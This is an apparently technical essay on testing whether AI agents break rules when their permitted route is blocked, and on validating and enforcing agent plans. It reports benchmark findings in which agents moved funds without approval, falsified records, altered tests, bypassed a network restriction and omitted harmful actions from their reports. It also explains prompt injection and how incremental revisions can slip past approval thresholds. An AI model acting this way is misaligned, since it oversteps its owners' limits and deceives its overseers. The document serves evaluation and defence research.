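To test whether an agent's actions are foreseeable, a tester has to write down the expected response to each surprise and then compare it with what the agent does in repeated runs. By the 3/n rule, if the agent responds as expected in all 30 runs, the rate of other responses is below about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At 30 runs each, ten surprises would take 300 runs and all 45 pairs would take another 1,350, so a tester with limited time might begin with pairs in which a payment or another irreversible action comes between the two surprises.

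These results eventually go out of date. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its prompt, model, tools or workflow changes. Recovery tests also need an updated list of assumptions, because a new model may solve the same task in another way, and the surprise that broke the old strategy may not affect the new one.

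## Testing what the agent does when its permitted route is blocked

An agent can recover from a surprise in a way that its owner would not have allowed. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) compares two runs of a task in which the agent was 500 credits short of the budget it needed and moving credits from another team required the finance department's approval. GPT-5.5 recorded that the official route was blocked, explained that the transfer needed approval and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 transferred the credits and recorded the problem as mitigated. A test that scores only task completion would mark GPT-5.5's run as a failure.

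Two hand-picked runs can't show how often either model behaves this way. A tester needs many runs to measure that, and a set of ordinary runs to compare them with.

### A blocked run and its control

A blocked-route test has a permitted route that fails, a forbidden route that works, a way to stop and report, and a control run in which the permitted route works. For the invoice agent, the permitted route is to verify the account in the supplier register. The forbidden route could be to pay the account used last year, which the instructions forbid until someone verifies it again. The agent can stop by passing the invoice to a clerk.

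| Set of runs | Supplier register | Paying last year's account | Passing the invoice to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Works | Possible but forbidden | Possible |
| Blocked | Down for the whole run | Possible but forbidden | Possible |
| Blocked, no way to stop | Down for the whole run | Possible but forbidden | Not possible |

The effect of adaptation is the difference between two violation rates:

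effect = v(blocked) − v(control).

Suppose the agent pays an unverified account in 12 of 60 blocked runs and 1 of 60 control runs. The outage then raises the violation rate by about 18 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 29. If there had been 11 violations in the control runs, the outage would explain almost none of the agent's behaviour, because the agent would break the rule almost as often when nothing went wrong. Comparing the second and third rows shows separately how much the option to stop helps.

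The forbidden route must also be available in the control runs, because otherwise the rate at which the agent takes it there would always be zero. The register must stay down in the blocked runs, because an agent can get past a brief fault by retrying. An agent that hands every invoice to the clerk would pass every blocked run, so the tester should also check that it pays invoices when the register works.

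### Ordinary errors with matched controls

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) come closest to this comparison in *Agent Meltdowns*. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching one from a website, and injected one of seven ordinary errors. These included missing files, protected files and websites that refused further requests. Each task also had a version without the error. They ran GPT-5 in four agent programs and seven other models in one or two of those programs.

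No instruction forbade particular actions, so the researchers listed 13 kinds of behaviour that could cause harm, including searching unrelated private files, contacting strangers and reporting false results. They had a language model look for these in the traces. It found at least one such behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 (64.9 percent) of 2,000 runs with an error. It found one across the 406 runs without an error.

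Errors also made runs two to three times as long, which gave the agents more opportunities to do harm. The gap per step was still very large, with 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 in runs with errors and 0.41 in runs without. The 0.41 may be slightly too low because it covers only runs in which the agent completed the task.

One of the researchers' trial runs shows why an owner might object to behaviour that no rule prohibits. An agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One was a well-known AI safety benchmark that included requests for bioweapon instructions. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

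The agents mentioned only about half of their medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final reports. Even when a harmful action succeeded, the report left it out 41 percent of the time. With GPT-5, the reporting rate ranged from 54 percent in one agent program, Magentic-One, to 86 percent in another, OpenAI's Codex. But Codex also produced 94 of GPT-5's 110 false or unsupported claims, so a high reporting rate doesn't make the reports reliable. Testers should therefore compare each final report with the trace.

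The problem persisted in more capable models, and five of the 13 behaviours became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. More reasoning effort helped GPT-5.4-mini adapt to changed command-line tasks but did not reduce harmful behaviour in GPT-5. Jha and colleagues caution that they had fewer runs for the other models, which limits the evidence for a trend.

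### Tasks that no permitted route can complete

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a permitted tool that always returns an error and a forbidden tool that works. The agent learns from its instructions that both tools would achieve the same result, that it must not use the forbidden one, and what harm using it would cause. The 979 scenarios involve simulated dangers in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself). While the task remains unfinished, the agent receives messages that put it under growing pressure, for example from lack of time or money. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

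Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for choosing the forbidden tool under pressure, at 79.0 percent. The tool's name also affected the results. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8 percent when the name sounded harmful and 59.3 percent when it sounded harmless, although the tool's function and the warnings about it were the same. Testers should therefore give the forbidden tool the name it would have in the real system.

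Sehwag and colleagues compare these results with a baseline without pressure in which the permitted tool also fails, so they measure how pressure affects an agent that is already blocked. To measure the effect of the block itself, a tester would have to add runs in which the permitted tool works.

Run length also affects the violation rate. If an agent had a 5 percent chance of using the forbidden tool after each message, it would use it at least once in 46 percent of runs with twelve messages. Violation rates from tests of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

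An agent's permitted route is also blocked when it can't meet its target honestly. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 such scenarios. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial each day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or falsify the records. Every scenario has a "mandated" version, which demands the result, and an "incentivized" version, which only makes clear that a good result matters. The table gives the share of runs with an intentional violation.

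| Model | Incentivized | Mandated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
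| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

The violation rate averaged 29.2 percent with the softer wording and 33.5 percent with the demand, so most violations did not depend on a direct order to reach the target. Each model had at most 40 runs per version, and GPT-5.5's apparent improvement under the demand is a difference of three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8 percent, because its 80 runs covered only 40 different scenarios.

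ODCV-Bench has no control condition in which the permitted route is open. It would be easy to add one to the trial scenario by putting 50 eligible patients in the database. If an agent still falsified records, an unreachable target could not be the reason.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes the violation easier to detect. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. The instructions give priority to the specification and forbid changes to the tests, so an agent whose program passes must have broken the rules. To make sure the bug-fixing tasks were impossible, the researchers removed any changed test that passed with either the original correct solution or the unmodified program.

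GPT-5 broke the rules in 76 percent of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects when one expected result was wrong, but in only 2.9 percent of short programming problems with the same kind of change. In another version of the short problems, two tests contradicted each other, and GPT-5 and o3 broke the rules more than 85 percent of the time with the two loosest prompts. With the strictest prompt, which included an instruction to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, the rates fell to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3.

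The original, solvable tasks can't serve as a control for violations here, because a correct program can pass their tests. A pass therefore doesn't show whether the agent broke a rule, and somebody would have to inspect the work to find out.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

On the bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 broke the rules 54 percent of the time and o3 49 percent, even though the strict prompt told them to stop. But stopping did not end the run. The agent had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received feedback on the tests it had failed. When Zhong and colleagues added an option that ended the run and flagged the task for a person, the rates fell to 9 percent for GPT-5 and 12 percent for o3. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Adding the option also slightly reduced success on the original tasks.

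*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found a similar effect in coding tasks with a permanent obstacle. Agents made unsafe requests only after they had seen enough evidence to conclude that they should stop, so a test that ended after the first error message would have missed them. When agents had no tool for reporting that they were blocked, Gemini 3.5 Flash made an unsafe request in 18.0 percent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4.2 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 4.1 percent and Kimi K2.5 in 3.3 percent. With the tool, only 29 runs contained such a request, 24 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and five from Claude Haiku 4.5.

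Permission to stop may have much less effect when it is only a sentence in the prompt. In one case from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, a failed study should have ended the work. All 13 agents calculated and reported that the study had failed, then carried on. When the instructions explicitly permitted them to stop, only two did, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. This was a single case, and the agents that continued did unnecessary analysis rather than anything forbidden. But it gives testers a reason to measure whether agents use a stop option, rather than assume they will because the prompt allows it.

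The program that runs a model can override the model's decision to stop. Jha and colleagues ran a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, partly in a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal. In one run, the agent stopped at a network restriction and recorded what it had found. The mode then prompted it to continue, and it bypassed the restriction to look for a file that had never existed.

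The agent can also lose the rule during a long run, when the program summarises the agent's history. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that had to plan the reversal of a faulty software release. It had instructions not to carry out the reversal, and to report and wait if a preliminary check failed. The check failed, and a tool for carrying out the reversal became available. The researchers compared runs in which the agent still had the rule with runs in which the summary had lost it. The runs were identical for the first two steps and diverged at the third. If the program summarises the agent's history, testers should therefore place some of the blocks after a summary.

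### What the Gray Swan tracker measures

The newest cheating figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its "reward hacking" benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates range from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are both at 4.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon is at 8.0 percent and Grok 4.7 is at 50.9 percent. The estimates are quite uncertain, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, but the uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

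It is unclear whether the scenarios involve obstacles. Gray Swan keeps them private, and the tracker's summary of the benchmark mentions neither a blocked route nor a control run. In the one scenario Faisal describes, the agent had to free space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent's permitted route may have been blocked, leaving no other way to free enough space, or the agent may have chosen the quickest way.

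| Test | What is in the way | What counts as a violation | Way to stop | Unobstructed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | An ordinary error | Harmful behaviour, as judged by a model | Ending with a report | Yes |
| PropensityBench | A tool that always fails | Using the forbidden tool | Declining until the messages run out | No; the baseline removes only the pressure |
| ImpossibleBench | Contradictory tests | Passing the tests | A flag, in some runs | Original tasks, but these don't reveal violations |
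| ODCV-Bench | A target out of honest reach | Intentional misconduct, as judged by four models | Reporting the shortfall | No |
| Gray Swan | Not specified | Cheating | Not specified | None mentioned |

A buyer can use the tracker to see which models cheat often. But its rates combine cheating that an agent would do anyway with any cheating caused by an obstacle. A model with a rate of 8 percent might cheat equally often in all conditions, or almost only when something blocks it, and the two cases would need different precautions.

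### Artificial pressure, suspicious models and disagreeing graders

A critic could reasonably say that PropensityBench tests models in a situation built to make them fail, since few real agents receive a dozen increasingly urgent messages while the only permitted tool keeps failing. The results of Jha and colleagues are a good answer to this, because their tests applied no pressure and used only errors that agents meet in normal use. Outside of tests, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 43.4 percent of which an automatic classifier labelled as overeagerness. Nobody has verified these reports, and most describe little or no damage. They also don't show how often agents misbehave, since nobody knows how many runs went well.

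A forecast of how often violations will occur in use depends partly on how often the surprise occurs in real runs, as with the adaptation gap, so blocked-run rates alone are not forecasts. Li and colleagues explicitly rule out reading their own figures that way. If the register is down in 5 percent of runs, the invoice agent that broke the rule in 12 of 60 blocked runs and 1 of 60 control runs would break it in about 2.6 percent of runs overall. The agent is twelve times as likely to break the rule when the register is down, but more than half of the violations would happen when the register is working. The owner would therefore gain more from finding out why the agent breaks the rule when the register is working.

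A model may also notice that it is being tested. It might then behave better than it would in use, or it might take the forbidden route because it believes nothing real is at stake, so the test could understate or overstate the risk. One of the six kinds of pressure in PropensityBench concerns evaluation awareness, and like the other five it made models more likely to choose the forbidden tool. This is some evidence that models don't always behave well when they know they are being tested, but it doesn't show what they do when they only suspect it.

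Comparing blocked runs with control runs removes the effect of suspicion only if the model is equally likely to suspect a test in both. Blocked runs may raise more suspicion, because it looks contrived when the permitted tool always fails and a forbidden one works. A tester can reduce this problem by copying outages and error messages from the agent's own logs, and by including harmless obstacles that have a permitted way around them.

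The last objection is that people disagree about what counts as a violation. The simplest reply is to choose a violation that a program can detect, such as a call to one named tool or a payment to an account that is not on the verified list. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable violations into command-line tasks because human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable. This approach finds only violations the tester thought of beforehand. Jha and colleagues needed a judge because their agents could do harm in ways that nobody had listed.

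Judges can agree fairly well if they have detailed instructions. In 96.5 percent of ODCV-Bench runs, at least three of the four model judges agreed on whether there was a violation. Jha and colleagues completely rewrote their severity guidance after experts reviewed the labels blind. Their grader then matched the experts on 96.5 percent of behaviour labels and 89.2 percent of severity labels. When a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged a sample of runs, it agreed with the grader only 82 percent of the time on whether a run contained harmful behaviour. That much disagreement could move a rate of 65 percent by many points, but it can't plausibly explain the difference between 65 percent and less than 1 percent.

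Judges also miss violations. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its cheating rates as lower bounds for this reason. The US standards agency NIST describes its own figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute rates. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of clean runs and misses a share m of violations, then

measured effect = (1 − f − m) × true effect.

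If f is 2 percent and m is 20 percent, the measured effect is 78 percent of the true one. The formula assumes the judge is equally accurate in both sets of runs. Blocked runs are usually longer, which may give the judge more chances to miss something or raise a false alarm, so people should check a sample of traces from each set without knowing the judge's verdicts.

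## Checking the plan before and during the run

Testing shows how often an agent breaks a rule under chosen conditions, but it doesn't prevent later violations. Checking the plan before the run might prevent them, because the agent hasn't yet paid anyone or deleted anything. Rejecting a bad plan at that point wastes only the work of making it.

The reviewer also sees all the steps together, which helps with rules about the whole run, such as a requirement to record every payment in the ledger. When the agent is about to pay, nobody can tell from the payment alone whether a record will follow, but the reviewer can check whether the plan includes a recording step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a team that responds to cyberattacks. An agent has to analyse an alert and then disconnect the affected computer from the network, and the disconnection requires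 approval. If the plan has no approval step, a check on the plan finds the problem before the agent calls any tools, and the agent can add the step. A check at the moment of disconnection would find it only after a long analysis.

### Stepping through a formal plan

Planning researchers usually describe actions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which records each action's preconditions and effects. A program called VAL checks PDDL plans by simulating them. It tests whether each action's preconditions are met, and then whether the final state matches the goal (*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, 2025).

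Suppose the invoice agent proposes to read the invoice, match it, get approval, pay, verify the account and record the payment. The validator starts with two facts, "invoice received" and "register available", and works through the plan:

| Action | Preconditions in the current state | Fact added |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | invoice received: yes | details known |
| 2. Match | details known: yes | invoice matched |
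| 3. Get approval | invoice matched: yes | payment approved |
| 4. Pay | details known: yes; payment approved: yes; account verified: **no** | none; the check fails |

According to *SCOPE* (2026), the feedback from such a check includes the number of the failing action, the missing facts and the unmet goals. In this example, action 4 fails because the fact "account verified" is missing, and both goals, a paid supplier and a recorded payment, remain unmet. This is enough information for the agent to move verification earlier in the plan and try again.

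For the correct six-step plan, the validator looks up nine preconditions, updates the state six times and tests the goal once. This is quick for simple formal plans because, as *PDDL2.1* (2011) explains, a plan is finite, so a program can simulate it from beginning to end. Finding a plan is usually harder, because a planner must choose the steps and their order. Researchers can also rule out errors in a validator. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) proves that a validator for plans with timed actions answers "valid" exactly when the plan meets the formal definition.

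Validation can mislead when its description of the world is wrong or incomplete. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) warns that the description used to validate an emergency team's plan may give the wrong number of responders or leave out constraints that people take for granted. The invoice validator likewise passes the correct six-step plan on the assumption that the register is available. To see how much depends on that assumption, a reviewer can remove "register available" from the starting facts and validate again. The plan then fails at step 3, which shows where an outage would break it but not what an adaptive agent would do next.

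### What ordinary language leaves out

Most language-model agents write their plans as a list of sentences. A program can't look up the preconditions of "verify the account, then pay", because the sentence doesn't list any. The sentence also doesn't specify whether a second copy of the invoice would count as verification. A reviewer has to guess what the plan means, and may approve one interpretation while the agent carries out another.

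In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had GPT-5 nano, a small model, plan each of 104 tasks on live websites once in ordinary language and once in PDDL. They compared its steps with plans based on human annotations. In the ordinary-language plans, 70.6 percent of the steps corresponded to something in the human plan, compared with 84.6 percent in the PDDL plans.

After a round of replanning, the ordinary-language plans gained irrelevant steps, and their share of matching steps fell to 65.0 percent. That share didn't change for the PDDL plans, but they left out 14.5 percent of the human steps, up from 2.2 percent. Reviewers of a revised formal plan should therefore look especially for missing steps.

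Formal notation doesn't guarantee that a plan's content is right. One human plan called for cars made between 1992 and 2015, but both of the model's plans filtered only for cars made before 2015. A model may also fail to carry out a good plan. When Aghzal and colleagues gave the model the human plans, it completed all the steps in only 38.5 percent of them.

A second language model can review plans that no validator can parse. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Goal-Plan-Action framework with a separate model judge for each of several questions. One judge rates plan quality (whether the plan suits the goal), and another rates plan adherence (whether the actions follow the plan). An agent can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by following a plan that doesn't answer the request.

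On 59 test runs, the plan-quality judge caught 10 of the 14 planning errors that human annotators had marked, but only 37 percent of its alarms matched a marked error. Some of the other alarms flagged real errors that the annotators had missed, so the share of correct alarms is probably higher. Such a judge can help a human reviewer find weak plans, but it is too unreliable to approve or reject them automatically.

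### How often agents keep to a plan they have declared

An approved plan is useful for prediction only if the agent follows it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera et al., 2026) tested whether agents do this, using four benchmarks and three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote a plan, received it in its prompt and then chose its actions one at a time. A program matched the plan's steps to the actions. It counted the plan's structure as kept if the agent carried out all the matchable steps in the planned order, even with extra actions in between.

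The table gives the share of runs that kept the structure, from the lowest of the three models to the highest.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

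Oota and colleagues give a range of 22 to 45 percent for the first three benchmarks, which omits Gemma's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench. With or without that result, most runs on those benchmarks departed from the plan. A six-step invoice plan would fall in the column where the household figures have dropped to between 5 and 21 percent.

Some decline is inevitable, since a longer plan has more steps to miss and missing one is enough to fail. But on ALFWorld the decline is steeper than this alone would explain. If an agent had the same chance of following each step, and completed about 40 percent of four- or five-step plans without missing one, it should do so for about 27 percent of plans with six or seven steps and 16 percent of plans with nine. The extra decline may occur because longer plans go with harder tasks, or because the model loses track of longer plans.

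The exact percentages may be unreliable, because two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed on only 71, and their agreement was weak after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement). The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The test also penalises some sensible behaviour. For example, the STRIPS robot would have failed it when it skipped a push because the box was already in place.

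### Making the program follow the plan

A developer can also build the plan into the program that runs the agent, so that the plan determines which step comes next. Oota and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. The figures are DeepSeek's success rates:

| Use of the plan | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, not enforced | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Enforced and never revised | 55.6% | 37.2% |
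| Enforced one step at a time, with revisions | 63.3% | 39.5% |
| Enforced as a tree of subgoals | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Up to four plans tried, best result kept | 91.8% | 40.0% |

The method that raised the ALFWorld score from 48.0 to 91.8 percent resets the environment and tries several plans, which an invoice agent can't do once it has paid someone. Holding the agent to a single unrevised plan gained only 7.6 points. Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, enforcing an unrevised plan did better than putting the plan in the prompt in nine, equally well in one and worse in two. The largest loss was 10 points, for DeepSeek on WebArena.

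So enforcement often made the agents more predictable without making them less successful, at least with these models. It fixed the order of the steps but didn't ensure that the agents finished them all. On ALFWorld, the agents completed every step of an unrevised plan in only 54 to 73 percent of tasks before reaching the action limit. An approver who needs the last step, such as recording the payment, still has to check that it happened.

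The study also found that plans can read well and still fail. Model judges gave DeepSeek's unenforced household plans an average of 2.84 out of 3, yet fewer than half of those runs succeeded. For individual tasks, the correlation between plan quality and success never exceeded 0.18. Reviewing a plan is better suited to finding forbidden or missing steps than to predicting whether the agent will succeed.

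### A compliance score and what it can miss

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit instead of a pass or fail. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, with four models and eight settings. One setting used the standard plan, which has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. Another used no plan. The other six used the standard plan without reproduction, without validation, with extra regression tests, with a final summary, in a different order, or with a reminder every five steps.

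Their score combines three measures:

- phase compliance = the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run
- order compliance = the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order ÷ the number of phases in the plan
- phase fidelity = the number of phases in the plan ÷ the number of different phases in the plan and the run together

overall compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

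In one run, the agent first tried to reproduce the bug at action 1, began navigating at action 5, patched the code at action 8 and validated the patch at action 10. The plan's order is navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, so the first appearances in that order are 5, 1, 8 and 10. Three of these (1, 8 and 10) are in increasing order, so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases appear, and if no other phase does, the other two measures are 1. The patch didn't fix the bug, but the overall score is still 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

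The same formula gives misleading results for the invoice agent. Suppose the agent reads the invoice, matches it, pays, gets approval, verifies the account and records the payment. All six steps appear and four of them are in order, so the score is (1 × 4/6 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.87. Suppose instead that the register is down, and the agent reads the invoice, matches it, tries to verify the account and passes the invoice to a clerk. Three of the six planned steps appear, in order, along with one step outside the plan, so the score is (3/6 × 3/6 × 6/7)^(1/3) = 0.60. The run in which the agent paid an unchecked account scores much higher than the one in which it stopped safely, because the formula gives every step and every reversal the same weight.

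The score can still be useful for comparing many runs, partly because people can agree on the phase labels it is based on. Two of the researchers and their program labelled 320 actions almost identically (a kappa of 0.99). The labelling was probably easier because the phases are broad and the sample used only the first example of each phase in a run. A developer who wants to measure adherence reliably should consider defining a few broad phases rather than asking a judge to match free-form sentences to actions.

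### What reminders and bad plans do

Removing the standard plan lowered the success rate of all four models, and the two DeepSeek models lost the most. Yet Devstral-small, a model specialised in programming, mostly went through the same four phases without being told to. When the instructions put patching before reproduction, it often reproduced the bug first anyway, so its training predicted the order better than the plan did. An observer who sees an agent follow a plan can't tell whether the plan caused the behaviour without also looking at runs that had no plan.

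Poor plans did more damage than having no plan. GPT-5 mini relied on validation to find its own mistakes, and its success rate fell sharply when the plan left that phase out. DeepSeek-R1's performance collapsed when the plan left out the reproduction phase, partly because in 349 cases it wrote tool calls in a format the program couldn't read. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about how well the model follows plans.

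A good plan can also make a model perform worse. In some tasks, the standard plan led a model to write a faulty test for the bug, and the model then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have remembered some of these fixes from training.

Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. Compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. Reminders are easy to add, but the model can still do things that aren't in the plan. On harder tasks from another benchmark, compliance was 13 percent lower on average, though that comparison covered only 31 tasks.

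### Adaptation or neglect

Departing from the plan can be a good decision. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing easier bugs, where the report already made the location clear, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. Other departures look more like forgetting. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan at the start of the prompt loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it, which is consistent with the finding that reminders help.

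The most useful way to tell the two apart from the trace is to check whether the skipped step's effect was already true. An invoice agent that skips matching because a clerk has already matched the invoice still has every fact it needs, but one that skips verification has broken a causal link. An auditor can also look shortly before the departure for a surprise that would explain it. If neither check settles the question, a tester can repeat the run with a reminder just before the skipped step. If the agent then carries out the step, it had probably lost track of the plan, but if it still skips the step, a habit or a deliberate choice is more likely.

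Because some departures from a plan are sensible, Liu and colleagues advise developers to treat compliance as a signal rather than something to maximise. A fall in compliance could trigger a reminder or a closer look. The adherence judge that Jia and colleagues built could help detect such falls. It caught 89 percent of the adherence errors that people had marked, although only 52 percent of its alarms matched a marked error. These errors were worth catching because annotators rated 52 of the 65 adherence errors as high-impact, compared with 129 of all 281 errors in those runs.

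Jia and colleagues count an agent as adhering to its plan if it follows a revised plan that it wrote during the run. This is fair to an adaptive agent, but an approver needs to know whether the agent followed the plan that was approved. If an agent replaces the register lookup with a second copy of the invoice, writes down the change and carries it out, it counts as fully adherent even though nobody approved the new plan.

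### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data

Security researchers have a stronger reason to hold an agent to its plan. A web page or an invoice can contain hidden instructions that a language model may follow as if they came from its user, an attack called prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes designs in which the agent commits to its actions before it reads anything an outsider could have written. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, and the assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the manager's address. Text hidden in the calendar can't add a third call or change the address, but it can change what the email contains.

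CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this further by writing the plan as a program. One model writes the program from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security rules before each tool call.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the paths already in its program, so untrusted data can influence which branch it takes but can't create a new one. In effect, the agent writes a fixed pipeline for each task and then runs it, so a reviewer can see every tool call it might make before it makes any.

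Fixing the calls doesn't ensure that their contents are right. If the program pays the account number printed on the invoice, a fraudster only has to print a different number. CaMeL needs a separate rule about data to prevent this. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check such rules before the run, including one that covers payments:

AG(send money → ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted)).

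AG means "in every state on every path". A value is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source. Under this rule, the invoice agent must take the account number from the register, provided the register counts as trusted. It must also take the amount from the matched order, because the amount on the invoice is untrusted too.

The CaMeLoT system converts the program into a diagram of states and transitions, and a model checker searches all its paths. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample, which the planning model uses to repair the plan. This extends validation from a single sequence to a plan with branches and loops. However, CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it could stop or continue after any round, so it may reject some safe plans. It can establish that verification comes before payment on every path, but not that the register will return a matching account, so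 rules that depend on actual values have to be checked during the run.

A fixed plan makes the agent less able to deal with surprises. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with and without CaMeL. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on an earlier benchmark as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, so the drop clearly depends on the tasks. It is likely to be largest where the agent has to see some data before it can decide what to do.

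That was also the main cause of failure in these tests. An ordinary agent could add a call when a result showed that it needed one, but a CaMeL agent could only follow branches its planner had foreseen. In other cases, an agent asked for data on one machine or period, received data on a nearby machine or period, and carried on. An invoice program could make the same mistake if the register returned the record of a company with a similar name and no branch compared the names.

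The guarantee also covers only a single agent. If one agent puts untrusted text into its instructions to another, the second agent treats that text as a trusted request and plans around it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which lowered success by another 3.2 points on average.

### Who approves a revised plan

An organisation that wants to approve an agent's plan and still let the agent adapt it has to decide which changes need approval. It can approve the plan once, require approval for every revision, or require it only for revisions whose plan distance (the number of actions dropped and added) exceeds a set limit.

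Approving a plan once, before the run, works well if the program enforces the plan and stops when anything unexpected happens. The organisation then has to accept that a fixed plan succeeds less often. If the agent is allowed to revise the plan freely after approval, the approval covers only the runs in which nothing goes wrong, where approval is least useful.

Having people approve every revision closes that gap but can take a lot of their attention. If people on Earth had to approve every change to the Perseverance rover's schedule, the rover would lose most of the benefit of planning on board. Frequent requests can also make approval less reliable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

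A distance threshold reduces the number of requests, but distance is a poor guide to danger. Suppose the invoice agent needs new approval only for revisions with a distance above 2:

| Revision | Distance | New approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the register, then verify | 1 | No |
| Pay first and verify afterwards | 0 | No |
| Check the account against a second copy of the invoice | 2 | No |
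| Have a clerk telephone the supplier, record the answer and schedule payment for next week instead of today | 5 | Yes |

The threshold sends the careful revision to a person but lets both dangerous ones through. A threshold therefore needs a second rule that sends a person any revision that breaks a listed commitment, whatever its distance. For a formal plan, a validator can check every revision against that rule with very little computation. This check would catch both dangerous revisions here, provided that only the register or a telephone call can make "account verified" true.

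The organisation should also measure distance from the last approved plan. If it measures from the previous revision instead, an agent can make three changes of distance 2 and end up six actions away from the approved plan without crossing the threshold.

Whether a threshold beats full review depends on how much the reviewers miss. Let u be the share of unsafe revisions that fall below the threshold and pass the automatic checks. Let m be the share of unsafe revisions that reviewers miss when they see everything, and m′ the share they miss when they see only the revisions sent to them. The threshold lets fewer unsafe revisions through if

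u + (1 − u)·m′ < m.

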